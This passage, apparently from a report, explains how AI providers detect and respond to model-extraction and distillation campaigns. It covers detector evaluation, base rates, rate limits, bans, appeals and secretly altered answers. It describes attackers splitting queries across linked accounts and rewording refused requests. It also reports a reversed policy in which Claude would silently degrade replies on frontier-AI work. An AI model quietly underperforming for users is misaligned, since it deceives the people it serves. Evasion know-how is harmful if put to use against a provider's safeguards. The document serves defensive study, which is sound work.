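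The rule might help detect key theft, but its ATLAS label doesn't match that either, because it refers to MITRE's *Full AI Model Access*, which describes an attacker who knows a model's architecture and parameters. The description of Elastic's Vertex rule mentions extraction, but its labels are for denial of service and cost harvesting. A buyer searching Elastic's rules for "model theft" would find the rule that doesn't examine model queries, and would miss the Vertex rule when searching for the extraction label.

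Some mappings are more informative. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group run by MITRE, names the Microsoft alerts it matches to each attack and rates the coverage as partial or significant. It rates the two wallet-attack alerts "significant" for cloud service hijacking, the abuse they describe. A buyer can use such a mapping to decide which alert to test, but it doesn't show how often the alert would catch the attack, because that depends on the threshold, the traffic and the attacker's behaviour.

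### What a company with 500 customers should buy and build

Suppose a company has fine-tuned a language model to classify goods for customs and explain each decision. It hosts the model on Microsoft Azure and serves 500 businesses, which connect through an API gateway with their own keys. Each business sends an average of 1,000 requests a day, and each request uses 2,000 tokens including the reply. The service therefore handles 500,000 requests and a billion tokens a day.

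The company sells through contracts, so an attacker can't open thousands of accounts in an afternoon. The most likely extractors are an existing customer, a competitor who has signed up through another business, and someone with a stolen key. Because the company knows its 500 customers, staff can also call one to ask about a change in its traffic.

A test on total volume would be of little use here. Suppose the daily total has a standard deviation of 15,000 requests and one customer goes from 1,000 requests a day to 5,000. The total rises by 4,000, or 0.27 standard deviations. If the customer's own daily count has a standard deviation of 150, the same increase is nearly 27 standard deviations. An extractor could add 45,000 requests a day before the total rose by three standard deviations, and at that rate would collect a million answers in a little over three weeks.

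The company should first set a quota for each customer, which most gateways can enforce. RAND rates the difficulty of extraction as low to moderate and says the attacks are relatively easy without safeguards such as access controls or query limits. The company can base each quota on the contracted volume and raise it when a customer asks. It should also turn off log-probabilities and token biases for customers who don't need them.

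The company should then build its own monitor for extraction, because the gateway's logs already identify each customer. Every day, the monitor would compare each customer's volume and timing with their past use and their contract. It could also run a test such as MMD on the content of each customer's last 1,500 requests, with a threshold based on individual benign customers. At the speed Liu and colleagues reported, testing 500 windows would take about 11 minutes. A false positive rate of 1% per customer per day would flag about five innocent customers daily, so the company would want a lower rate.

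The company can start from published searches and rules. Microsoft has published searches for abnormal model usage. Elastic has a volume rule for Microsoft Foundry, the platform for hosting models on Azure, but it groups requests by the caller's network address, which for this company might always be its own server. Another Elastic rule for Foundry counts refused requests by gateway subscription. If every customer has a separate subscription, the company could count all requests the same way.

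An in-house monitor can also use information that an outside product would lack, such as which customers have permission to train models on the answers. It can record that a customer has announced a large project, so the extra traffic doesn't set off an alarm.

A good reason to buy cloud threat detection as well is that a thief with the company's own Azure credentials can query the model directly, bypassing the gateway and its logs. Microsoft's alert for changes in access patterns might catch this. At Microsoft's list price of $0.0008 per 1,000 tokens, checking 30 billion tokens a month would cost $24,000, or $48 per customer. Microsoft offers a 30-day free trial for up to 75 billion tokens, so the company could test the service on all its traffic before deciding. If the company already uses Elastic, it could first try the rule that flags a new user reading Foundry keys, which may cost much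 less to run.

The company has little reason to buy bot management unless it also has a public sign-up page or a web version of the product. It may want a prompt firewall to block injection, but shouldn't rely on it to stop extraction. An AI runtime product such as HiddenLayer's could save the company from building the content test itself, if it passes a trial.

None of this would catch a customer that saves the replies to its usual 1,000 requests a day, which would give it 365,000 training examples after a year. The company would have to rely on its contract with that customer or on evidence from a competing product.

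### What to ask in a trial

A vendor's standard demonstration may not include model extraction. Microsoft's workshop for its AI alerts, for instance, simulates a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around a model's safety rules), a phishing link and a suspicious client program. The company should get written answers to these questions before starting its own test.

| Question for the vendor | Why the company needs to know |
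|---|---|
| Which alert should go off during extraction, and what triggers it? | A vendor that can only point to an ATLAS or OWASP label may not have such an alert. |
| Does the product compare requests, customers, cloud credentials or the whole service? | A baseline for the whole service can hide one customer's extraction. |
| If we send a customer ID with each request, does the detector use it? | Some products might only display the ID in an alert that they based on total traffic. |
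| Does the product support our fine-tuned model? | Microsoft's plan covers specified groups of models, so hosting a model on Azure may not be enough. |
| How long does it take to learn normal usage? | Microsoft's alert for unusual sensitive data stays off for a period on new resources. A trial could end before a similar detector is ready. |
| Where do our customers' prompts go, and how long do you keep them? | The contracts may forbid sharing or storing them. |
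| Which extraction attacks have you tested, and how many false alarms did you get on what traffic? | A result for image classifiers or for bots says little about a customs model. |
| Can we export the score for every customer, including those below the threshold? | Without the scores, the company can't tell a near miss from a complete failure. |

The company can then stage its own extraction. It might create one test account that sends 20,000 varied customs questions in a week, and a group of ten accounts that split the same questions among them. A third test could add extraction queries to a copy of a customer's traffic, since a customer might mix such queries with its normal work.

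Each test account needs a benign counterpart that is just as new and sends as many requests. Otherwise the company could mistake an alert about a new account for one about extraction, as Classmethod's test suggests. The benign accounts could replay a real customer's bulk work, if the contract allows it. If the product flags both kinds of account equally often, it is detecting new or busy accounts, which the company can do with its own gateway logs.

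## Measuring whether a detector works

A detector can catch every simulated attack and still be of little use, because its alarms may come after the attacker has what they wanted or may be mostly false. A provider can check for both problems before relying on the detector by testing it under conditions that resemble its own service. Suppose a provider handles 15 million requests a day and divides them into 10,000 windows of 1,500 requests each.

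### Setting up the test

The provider first decides whether an alarm refers to a request, an account, a group of linked accounts or a window of requests. Every count in the test then has to use that unit. The choice also limits how early an alarm can come, because linked accounts together fill a window much faster than any one does alone.

The provider sets the threshold on one set of data and tests it on another. Splitting requests at random puts the same customers and the same week's events in both sets, which makes the false positive rate look too low. Calibrating on past weeks and testing on later ones is more realistic. Snigdha Khilar did this with public chat logs in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*. Thresholds meant to give false alarms in 1% of weeks gave them in 12% of later weeks.

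Test data also becomes less useful each time a designer looks at the results and adjusts the detector. Khilar developed several detectors on the same 24 weeks of data, then froze every setting and ran them once on 17 weeks not used in the design. Three of the detectors looked useful on the original weeks, where they caught 21%, 36–42% and 44–48% of the campaigns that mixed extraction queries with ordinary prompts. On the new weeks, the first two caught none of these campaigns and the third caught 50–57%.

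The test should include attacks that the detector's designers never used, with queries drawn from different kinds of sources. The provider should report results for each attack separately, because a detector can catch one completely and miss another, as MMD did in the benchmark by Liu, Zhao and colleagues. A separate test should cover attackers who know about the detector.

Khilar scored each window with and without the simulated campaign, and counted a detection only if the alarm disappeared when the campaign was removed. Otherwise, a detector that flagged 12% of windows at random would appear to catch 12% of attacks.

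The provider then decides how many false alarms it can accept. If its analysts can investigate 40 windows a day, the false positive rate has to stay below 0.4%. If an alarm automatically suspends a customer, the provider may accept only one false alarm a day, a rate of 0.01%. Setting a threshold that strict requires a lot of benign traffic, because only one benign score in 10,000 should exceed it. The 1,000 benign comparisons that Liu, Guo and Dong used for calibration would be too few.

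The results need a margin of error. If a detector raises no false alarms on n independent benign cases, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 benign cases with no false alarms.

Test cases have to be independent, and windows from the same week are not. One of Khilar's detectors raised no false alarms in 960 windows, but those windows came from only 24 weeks. Counting weeks puts the upper limit on the false-alarm rate at about 12%, compared with about 0.3% if every window is treated as independent. Detection rates are also uncertain when a test includes few attacks. The test by Li and colleagues had eight, and a detector that caught all eight could still have a true detection rate as low as 69%.

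### What the attacker has when the alarm goes off

An alarm after 200 queries and an alarm after 200,000 count equally toward the true positive rate. A tester should therefore record how many queries the attacker had sent when the alarm fired, then train a surrogate model on exactly the answers received by that point. A second surrogate, trained without any of the target's answers, shows what the attacker could have built without querying the target.

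*SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, recommends plotting how often the surrogate, the attacker's copy, agrees with the target model against the number of queries. Marking the point on that curve where the detector raised an alarm shows what it prevented. The survey also recommends that researchers state what they count as a query, since a single request for an explanation can make the target model run many times.

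The next table shows how accurate the copies were in the VarDetect experiments by Pal and colleagues, with and without blocking.

| Target and attack images | Blocked at the alarm | 10,000 queries, no detector | 100,000 queries, no detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, altered real images | 75.5% | 80.9% | 84.7% |
| Clothing, unrelated photographs | 10.0% | 65.1% | 79.6% |
| Traffic signs, altered real images | 54.1% | 74.0% | 90.4% |
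| Traffic signs, unrelated photographs | 7.4% | 53.0% | 85.7% |

VarDetect raised an alarm in all four cases, so its true positive rate would be the same in every row. The attackers who sent unrelated photographs of clothing got a copy no more accurate than guessing among ten classes. Those who altered real images of clothing kept 89% of the accuracy they would have reached with 100,000 queries.

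Early answers often improve a copied model more than later ones. Khilar trained a small language model on answers to mathematics questions and tested it on school-level problems. The model scored 3.5% before training and gained 7.5 percentage points from 1,000 queries, 10.4 from 3,000 and 15.9 from 10,000. The simulated attacker sent 1,640 queries a week, so an alarm at the end of the first week came after a gain of 8.8 points, more than half the gain from 10,000 queries.

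A different small model, which already had some mathematical skill, gained 9.8 points from the first 100 queries and nothing more from 900. It mainly learned the expected answer format. A detector that waits for 1,500 queries could not have prevented that gain. Both results come from tiny models and one benchmark, so they are weak evidence of how fast a large company's model would improve.

The right way to measure an attacker's copy of a model depends on what the attacker wants. In another VarDetect test with unrelated photographs, the blocked attacker's copy of the clothing model was right only 12% of the time. But 56% of the deceptive images that Pal and colleagues made with the copy also fooled the original, compared with 79% when there was no detector, so the copy would still have been useful to an attacker looking for weaknesses.

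Testers also need more than one measure for language models. Liu, Zhao and colleagues found that surrogates from the Model Leeching attack scored 61.1% on tests of ability, slightly more than the 59.1% for QEDKS. But on similarity to the target's answers, where unrelated texts score about 0 and a perfect match scores 1, Model Leeching scored only 0.07, compared with 0.35 for QEDKS. A tester who measured only similarity would have concluded that Model Leeching had barely copied anything.

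### Delay, cost and replacement accounts

Detection delay includes the time to fill a window, calculate the score and have somebody review the alarm. A test that measures delay only until the software raises its alarm omits the review time. In Alibaba's campaign, which reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day, one extra day of review at the peak would have let through about 2% of the campaign's total exchanges.

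An evaluation should state how much computing time a detector needs per request and how much waiting time it adds for customers. MMD takes about 1.3 seconds per window, or 0.9 milliseconds per request, and the provider can run the test after sending the answers. The example provider would need less than four hours of computing a day on similar hardware. OSD makes customers wait an extra 17 to 34 milliseconds per query, according to tests by Li and colleagues. Yao and colleagues gave FDINet's throughput as 838.36 queries without a unit of time, so the figure is hard to use.

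Banned attackers may open new accounts, so another useful measure is how many accounts they need. According to Liu, Guo and Dong, SEAT's designers reported that attackers who adapted to it needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts. Whether that stops attackers depends on how much an account costs.

### Why most alarms can be false

Precision is the share of alarms that are true. It depends on the base rate π as well as on the detector:

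precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose 10 of the provider's 10,000 daily windows contain an attack, and the attacker sent 10% of the queries in each of those 10 windows. The base rate is 0.1%. The next table applies the rates that Liu, Guo and Dong measured for MMD and for their adapted version of PRADA when an attacker sent that share of the queries.

| | MMD | Adapted PRADA |
|---|---|---|
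| False positive rate | 0.3% | 7.3% |
| True positive rate | 93.7% | 25.4% |
| False alarms per day, from 9,990 benign windows | 30 | 729 |
| True alarms per day, from 10 attack windows | 9.4 | 2.5 |
| Precision | 24% | 0.3% |

Analysts would have to investigate about four MMD alarms to find one attack, compared with about 288 alarms from the adapted PRADA.

Accuracy and balanced accuracy are both misleading when attacks are rare. If benign windows are 999 times as common as attack windows, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time. Liu, Guo and Dong report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of attack windows caught and the share of benign windows left alone. The adapted PRADA scores 71.0% and MMD scores 95.1%. A score of 71% sounds mediocre but usable because balanced accuracy gives both kinds of window equal weight, even though nearly all windows are benign.

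AUROC has a related weakness because it summarizes performance across every possible threshold, including those that would produce more alarms than analysts could handle. Khilar's most robust detector had an AUROC of 97% on the campaigns designed to be hardest to detect, but caught only 4% of them at the threshold in use.

Precision depends on the share of windows that contain an attack. If 1,000 of the 10,000 windows contained an attack, MMD would raise 937 true alarms and 27 false ones, for a precision of 97%. A vendor that tests its product on equal numbers of attack and benign windows can therefore truthfully advertise a higher precision than its customers will get.

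Precision is also very sensitive to the false positive rate. To have as many true alarms as false ones at the original base rate, MMD would need a false positive rate of about 0.09%. When Khilar tested MMD on whole weeks of chat logs, with thresholds meant to give a 1% false positive rate, the actual rate was 11.6%. At that rate, the example provider would get about 1,159 false alarms a day, and precision would fall below 1%. The comparison is rough because Khilar's windows were built differently, but it shows how much precision depends on the false positive rate, which the provider can only measure on its own traffic.

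Precision should be measured in the same unit as the action that follows. When one of Khilar's detectors flagged a group, 94% to 100% of the accounts in it belonged to the simulated attacker. But the group contained only 12% to 31% of the attacker's accounts, so banning it would have left most of them active.

### Rates per request, per window and per customer

The number of false alarms depends on how many decisions a detector makes as well as its false positive rate. Anthropic claims a rate of at most 0.1% for its reasoning classifier, which judges individual requests, while MMD has a rate of 0.3% per window of 1,500 requests. On an assumed 100 million requests a day, nearly all of them benign, a classifier with a 0.1% rate would wrongly block about 100,000 requests. The same traffic makes 66,667 windows, so MMD would raise about 200 false alarms.

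A false alarm can also do more harm when it flags a window of requests than when it blocks a single one. A customer can often rephrase a blocked request, but after a false alarm on a window, an analyst may examine 1,500 requests and the customer may lose their account.

If the classifier's errors were spread at random, a customer sending 20 requests a day would have a 45% chance of at least one wrongly blocked request in 30 days. A coding agent making 200 calls per task would be interrupted in 18% of its tasks. About 78% of benign windows would contain at least one blocked request, so a provider that treated every block as evidence against an account would soon suspect most of its busy customers.

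In practice, false positives would probably fall mostly on a few customers, such as developers who debug a model's reasoning. A provider should therefore also report what share of customers had any request wrongly blocked, and how many wrongful blocks the worst-affected customers had.

*Let Them Steal* (2026), which describes a defence that sets traps for extractors, raises the same concern about heavy users. It reports a simulation of 500 benign sessions of 50 queries each and also examines particular kinds of heavy user, none of whom set off the trap. The hardest case was a student revising for an exam by asking for one definition after another. That profile's 95th-percentile suspicion score was 0.57, just below the threshold of 0.60, so slightly more intense revision might have set off the trap. Simulated students are also a weak substitute for real ones.

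Testing the same account repeatedly also makes a customer's chance of a false alarm higher than the advertised rate. If an honest customer fills one window a day and each test has an independent 0.3% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one within a year is 67%. On Khilar's untouched weeks, a quarter of the simulations without any attack raised an alarm within 16 weeks, about what a weekly false-alarm rate of 1.8% would produce.

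A sequential test can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. One kind keeps a running total that starts at 1. Each week it multiplies the total by a factor above 1 if the new score ranks high among past benign scores, and by a factor below 1 if it doesn't. The factors are chosen so that the total doesn't grow on average when traffic is benign. If the alarm goes off when the total reaches 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 1%. An attack that multiplied the total by five each week would set off the alarm in the third week, when the total reached 125.

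The drawback of the sequential version is a later alarm. For one of Khilar's detectors, it typically raised its first alarm in the third week of a campaign instead of the first. The surrogate had gained 12.7 points by the later alarm, compared with 8.8 by the earlier one.

### Faults in the test data

Many tests use attack queries about one subject and benign queries about others, so the detector may be recognising the subject rather than the attack. Khilar checked for this by simulating an honest team that sent questions from a public mathematics test through 3 or 10 accounts to evaluate a model. Khilar had designed one detector to recognise machine-generated training questions. On the untouched weeks, it flagged the team, whose questions were written by people, 87–88% of the time and a real distillation campaign 86% of the time.

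A tester can expose this fault with two control groups, one of honest customers who ask about the attacker's subject and one of attackers who ask about ordinary subjects. If the detector flags the first group and misses the second, its true positive rate on the original test is weak evidence that it detects extraction.

Public datasets are also poor substitutes for real customer traffic. The chat logs that Khilar used have no account names, so Khilar treated each scrambled network address as an account, although several people may share an address. Khilar built the simulated attackers' accounts by drawing prompts from a pool of many people's questions. Even when these were random real prompts with no extraction purpose, a detector ranked the windows that contained them above benign ones with an AUROC of 88%. The detector was probably responding in part to how the accounts had been put together,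 since a real person tends to return to the same few subjects.

Tests often give attackers a far larger share of the traffic than they would have on a real service. In Khilar's main tests, 50 attack accounts made up 14% to 50% of each window. On a real service with 100,000 accounts, they would make up 0.05%. When the attackers' share was between 0.4% and 2.5%, Khilar found no detector that caught many attacks and also kept to its intended false positive rate.

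A detector's results on one kind of traffic may not carry over to another. SEAT's designers reported that it flagged fewer than 0.05% of benign accounts that sent images. When Liu, Guo and Dong applied the original method to text, it flagged 14.3% of benign accounts and 15.0% of attackers, so it barely distinguished between the two.

### Measuring a detector on live traffic

Once a detector is in service, operators can estimate its precision by investigating its alarms. Its true positive rate is much harder to estimate because nobody knows how many attacks it missed.

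A provider can test its detector by planting attacks. Staff or contractors open accounts in the ways that real attackers do, run an extraction campaign and record when it began. If the analysts don't know which accounts are planted, the exercise also measures how long they take to investigate and whether they reach the right conclusion. The testers can train a surrogate model on the answers to see what an attacker would have gained. The provider must keep planted queries out of its benign calibration data, or the detector will learn to treat them as normal.

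If the detector catches 18 of 20 planted campaigns, its estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99%. This estimate applies only to campaigns like the planted ones. A provider with a budget for 20 campaigns would learn more by planting a few of each of several kinds, even though the estimate for each kind would be less certain.

Reviewers can also check a sample of the windows that raised no alarm. In the base-rate example, MMD misses fewer than one attack window a day among nearly 10,000 unflagged ones, so reviewers picking windows at random would examine about 15,800 on average to find one. They would do better to sample more heavily from windows that scored just below the threshold and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. If 500 windows fall in that range and reviewers find 2 attacks in a random 100 of them, the estimate is 10 missed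 attacks in the whole range.

If the team reviews 300 of the other 9,461 unflagged windows and finds no attacks, as many as 94 of the 9,461 could still contain one. A review of this size can reveal that a detector is failing badly, but not that it works well. Reviewers may also misjudge what they read because extraction prompts look ordinary. They need the account records and sometimes the customer's explanation.

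A provider with two unrelated detectors can use the overlap between their results to estimate how many campaigns both missed. Suppose a content test finds 40 campaigns in a year, account linking finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. Account linking found 12 of the content test's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all campaigns, there were about 100 in total. The two methods together found 58, so they missed about 42. This estimate is too low if both methods tend to find the same easy campaigns, which is likely.

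Evidence of extraction sometimes emerges later, when a competitor releases a model that appears to be a copy. If the provider still has its old logs, it can search them for the campaign and check whether the detector scored it highly. These cases are a biased sample because they exclude companies that used their copies privately.

Tests for whether a model has been copied are not yet reliable enough to show whether a detector missed an extraction. Some defences add a faint statistical signal to a model's answers, intended to carry over to any surrogate model trained on them. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tried three of these. One often left no detectable signal in the surrogate, another sometimes changed the detection score in the wrong direction, and the third gave its clearest result on only one kind of attack. They also tried DuFFin, which compares a suspected copy's answers to a set of diagnostic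 questions with the original's. It did not consistently rank extracted models above unrelated ones. A negative result from any of these tests is therefore weak evidence that a detector caught every extraction.

Even a correct positive result wouldn't show which accounts had collected the answers, or whether the copier had bought them from a reseller.

### Who has checked the published results

Most re-tests of extraction detectors come from researchers with a competing method, such as Yao and colleagues (FDINet) and Li and colleagues (OSD). These comparisons can reveal real weaknesses, but the researchers have more reason to tune their own method carefully than to tune the others. The benchmark by Liu, Zhao and colleagues covers more methods under one set of conditions, but it isn't independent of MMD's designers either.

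Khilar's study is the closest thing to an outside check of MMD. It used real people's conversations and data from a period that had no influence on the design, and the code is public. Khilar also wrote down 184 predictions before running the experiments and published the 74 that failed. However, no outside party recorded when the predictions were made, and the study compared MMD with new detectors that Khilar had designed. The logs come from a free chatbot, so they provide little evidence about business customers who send requests through an API.

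No outside group appears to have published a test of an extraction detector on a commercial provider's own traffic. A provider could allow such a test without handing over its customers' prompts. The evaluators would design test extraction campaigns and run them from accounts the provider couldn't identify. The provider would commit to an alarm threshold in advance and report every alarm raised during the test. The evaluators would then compare the alarms with their records.

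## Responding to an alert

In the base-rate example, only about one MMD alarm in four came from a real attack. A provider that banned the account behind every alarm would ban innocent customers about three times as often as attackers. Someone has to investigate an alarm before the provider acts, unless the automatic response is mild enough to undo.

### From alarm to decision

The analyst first checks the links between the flagged accounts for mistakes, then looks for an ordinary explanation. That search starts with records the customer couldn't have invented to explain the traffic, such as the contract, any permission to distil and past correspondence with the sales team.

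Investigators can test each explanation for an alert by comparing the traffic it would produce with the logs. A retailer labelling its catalogue should send each product about once and then stop. An app with many new users should be busiest when those users are awake. A company that evaluates models should have sent the same questions to earlier models. An explanation becomes less likely if the expected pattern is missing from the logs.

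Each finding changes the odds that an alarm is real. An alarm with a 24% chance of being real has odds of 24 to 76. If all the accounts used disposable email addresses, and this is 20 times as common among extractors as among innocent groups that set off the alarm, the odds become 480 to 76, a probability of about 86%. If the accounts instead belong to a registered company with a long payment history, and this is ten times as common among the innocent groups, the probability falls to about 3%.

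The analyst also estimates what the attacker has already taken. Suppose a cluster sent 300,000 requests, 200,000 of them with a suspicious template, and the provider refused 10,000 of the templated ones. The attacker then has 190,000 useful answers. At 800 tokens each, that is 152 million tokens, or about 2.4% of Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning data.

The analyst can use this estimate to work out how much the attacker would gain from a delay. Two more days at the same rate would give the attacker about 25,000 more answers, an increase of 13%. If the campaign had begun only yesterday, two more days would triple the total. Waiting therefore increases the attacker's total by the largest proportion at the start of a campaign, when the analyst has the least evidence.

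A response is worthwhile when the probability of an attack is above C/(B + C), where B is the harm it prevents if the customer is an attacker and C is the harm it causes if the customer is innocent. If a temporary rate limit would cause a quarter as much harm as it would prevent, the threshold is 20%, so even the original alarm would justify it. If a ban would cause nine times as much harm as it would prevent, the threshold is 90%, and the disposable email addresses aren't enough evidence to reach it. Nobody can measure B and C precisely, but writing down rough values helps a tired analyst treat similar customers alike.

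### Watching, slowing and checking identity

Closer logging is the mildest response. The attacker's campaign continues unhindered at first while the provider collects evidence. An innocent customer loses some privacy, since the provider may store prompts it would normally delete, which some contracts forbid.

A rate limit makes an attacker wait or use more accounts. If a provider has linked the accounts in a pool, it can limit their combined traffic. Zhipu's cleaning tool processed 770,609 exchanges in ten days. Under a joint limit of 5,000 exchanges a day, that would have taken about five months, unless Zhipu found accounts that Anthropic hadn't linked. The Tribune lists usage caps among the measures that Anthropic announced in October.

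Such a limit may make an innocent customer's overnight job take a week, or stop the customer's own product from working for its users. The provider can reduce the damage by setting the limit just above the customer's past usage and telling the customer the reason for it.

An identity check makes an attacker spend time and money on each account, because somebody has to supply a document or register a company. Passing the check is weak evidence of honesty, since resellers can pay real people to do it. An innocent customer has to hand over personal information and may lose access while waiting. If the customer is a business, calling a number already on file is quicker and less intrusive than asking an employee for a passport.

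### Blocking requests and charging for them

Blocking a request denies the attacker that answer, but each refusal also gives them information they can use to reword the request and try again. An honest customer can do the same if they know what happened.

When Anthropic refuses a request to one of its recent models, the response names the category of the rule involved. According to *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's help page for developers, refusals for extracting reasoning usually come from prompts that ask Claude to put its thinking in the reply, for example in a "reasoning" field of a program's output format. Many honest developers use such fields, so Anthropic suggests asking for a short explanation instead. A developer who is still refused after rewording the request can contact support with the request ID.

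Clubic reported that since September 24, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its classifiers block before Claude writes anything. The charge applies to three categories: biological harm, help with developing competing AI models, and reasoning extraction. Anthropic says it chose these categories because they produce few false positives, and that the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It doesn't charge for blocked cybersecurity requests unless Claude has already started to answer.

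Charging for blocked requests does little to deter an attacker who tests short prompts, though it matters more to one who sends long prompts or millions of requests. Suppose input costs $5 per million tokens. The attacker who tried more than 12,000 techniques on Claude would have paid about $120 if the provider had blocked 12,000 prompts of 2,000 tokens each. An honest company could owe $500 if a fault made its coding agent repeat a blocked 100,000-token request 1,000 times overnight.

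Blocked requests also count against the customer's rate limits, so a faulty program can use up the allowance for ordinary work. KultureGeek points out that a customer who has done nothing wrong may find the charge for blocked requests hard to accept. A provider could waive the charge for a customer's first few blocked requests and refund any that a reviewer finds were harmless.

### Banning accounts

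A banned attacker has to buy a replacement account, so earlier bans cost the attacker more. At an assumed $5 per account, the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February cases would have cost $120,000, or 0.75 cents for each of the 16 million exchanges. If Anthropic had banned every account after 50 exchanges, the attackers would have needed 320,000 accounts, costing $1.6 million, or 10 cents per exchange.

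Some of the tens of thousands of bans that Anthropic announced in October came less than two hours after a campaign began, according to Clubic. Two hours is fast for an investigation, but a campaign running at Alibaba's peak rate would have collected nearly 250,000 exchanges by then, more than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February, though new campaigns probably start more slowly. It is also unclear from Anthropic's wording how often it acts that fast.

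Asianet Newsable reported that OpenAI acts against a similar number of accounts, thousands to tens of thousands a week, and that the pace rose sharply over the summer. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) that OpenAI removes whole networks at once so that copiers get less data, more slowly and at a higher cost. This gives a network's operator less time to move work to the remaining accounts. It also means an innocent customer can lose their account because of one false link.

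In response to the campaign it disclosed in September, OpenAI banned or restricted fraudulent accounts, strengthened its controls on sign-ups and infrastructure, and widened its monitoring for related networks, according to The Tribune. It also worked with outside providers to disrupt accounts that reached its models through their services, and shared its findings with the Frontier Model Forum and the government, Tom's Hardware reported. Restricting some accounts instead of banning them makes sense here, because OpenAI wasn't sure that everyone in the cluster of 15,000 users belonged to one operation.

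If a provider closes a business's account by mistake, the business may lose a working product, its stored conversations and the trust of its own customers. An individual may lose a monthly subscription and some saved work. The provider loses the revenue in either case.

Anthropic said it had given up significant revenue and trillions of tokens of paid traffic to fight distillation. It published no dollar figure, but the sum may be small for a company of its size. Assuming five trillion tokens at an average of $5 per million, the lost traffic would be worth $25 million. That is about 0.04% of a year's revenue for Anthropic, which was reportedly running at $65 billion a year in August, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse*. A smaller provider that got a tenth of its revenue from a suspected reseller would have a much harder decision.

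### Altering answers without notice

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation, so that the attacker gains less from it.

A provider can respond to an alert by making the account's answers slightly worse instead of banning it. A banned operator knows immediately that the provider has found the account, and may have another one working within hours. If the answers are only slightly worse, the operator may keep paying for them for weeks and then train a model on them, which gives the provider time to study the whole network. The altered answers could also spoil data the operator has already collected, if the operator can't tell which part of it is good.

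The attacker would probably notice the provider's alterations, given the quality checks that the same advisory describes. Suppose an attacker mixes in 400 questions with known answers, of which the model normally gets 90% right. The score would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If the alterations cut accuracy to 80%, the score would fall by nearly seven standard deviations. The 400 questions would be a tiny fraction of a campaign of millions of queries.

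Honest customers usually ask questions because they don't know the answers, so they are much less likely to notice the same drop in answer quality. A wrongly flagged programmer might spend a day looking for a fault that the provider introduced. Customers who don't know about the alteration also can't appeal, so the provider may never learn of its mistake.

Even when a provider correctly identifies an extractor, altered answers may reach innocent people. If Anthropic had put errors into the answers that Moonshot and DeepSeek relayed, those companies' customers would have received them too.

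A provider could alter an answer without making it wrong, by leaving out some intermediate steps or adding a faint statistical signal that helps identify a copy later. These changes do less harm to an innocent customer than a wrong answer would. However, leaving out steps makes the answer less useful to a student who wants to learn the method, and Liu, Zhao and colleagues got unreliable results when they tested such signals.

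Whether to alter answers depends on how sure the provider is that the accounts are extracting its model. If it is only fairly sure, altered answers will harm customers who can't defend themselves. A provider sure enough to accept that harm could usually ban the accounts instead. Alteration is clearly better only when the provider is nearly certain, a ban would achieve little because replacement accounts are ready, and no innocent person is likely to receive the answers. Few of the reported campaigns clearly meet all these conditions.

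### The reaction to Fable 5's hidden safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic tried something similar for a different purpose. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the document that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that it would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building training pipelines or designing AI chips. It would modify the prompt, steer the model's internal activations or use a lightly retrained version, without telling the user.

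Anthropic's measures against distillation attempts were separate from these safeguards. According to the same passage, they were visible to users, as were the measures for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* shows that a response blocked for attempted reasoning extraction named that category, and the developer could see that no answer had come from Fable.

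Anthropic had disclosed the hidden safeguards in general, but Claude users could not tell whether they had affected a particular reply. The company estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. At an assumed 100 million requests a day, that would be 30,000 requests daily. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with its maker's goals.

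Anthropic reversed the policy within days after an outcry from researchers. It apologised and said flagged requests would visibly go to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take time to make robust because people can probe them, whereas it could target hidden ones more narrowly and release them quickly with very few false positives. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

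The episode shows that customers may object strongly even when a company expects to affect very few of them, because no customer can check whether they are affected. The advisory's recommendation, published three months later, would create the same doubt for any customer whose work could resemble distillation. The episode doesn't show whether altered answers work against distillers.

### Appeals

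Outsiders can learn little about wrongful bans from appeal figures. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 successful appeals for the second half of 2025. These figures cover every kind of violation, not just distillation.

About 3.3% of appeals succeeded, overturning 0.12% of bans. The true share of wrongful bans is probably higher than 0.12%, because some innocent people never appeal, and lower than 3.3%, because innocent people have more reason to appeal than fraudsters with spare accounts. For 1.45 million bans, that range is 1,700 to about 47,000 mistakes, assuming the reviewers decided the appeals correctly.

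Appeals are harder to judge when the provider can't read the customer's prompts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) describes a system for API customers whose prompts OpenAI doesn't retain. Software looks for patterns across related requests and sends OpenAI a limited signal about the type of activity, without the text. The customer can investigate the alert using its own records and share details with OpenAI to appeal a decision or explain legitimate work.

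This protects the customer's data, but it leaves the customer to find the evidence. A company that didn't keep its own logs might not be able to show what it had asked. When OpenAI previewed the system in August, The Indian Express noted that there were few details on how it would handle false positives.

### An evaluation company sets off the detector

Suppose a company tests language models for banks. When a provider releases a new model, the company sends it 12,000 finance questions twice each, using six accounts and one fixed template. For some questions, the template includes a "reasoning" field. The provider's classifier blocks 1,800 of the 24,000 requests.

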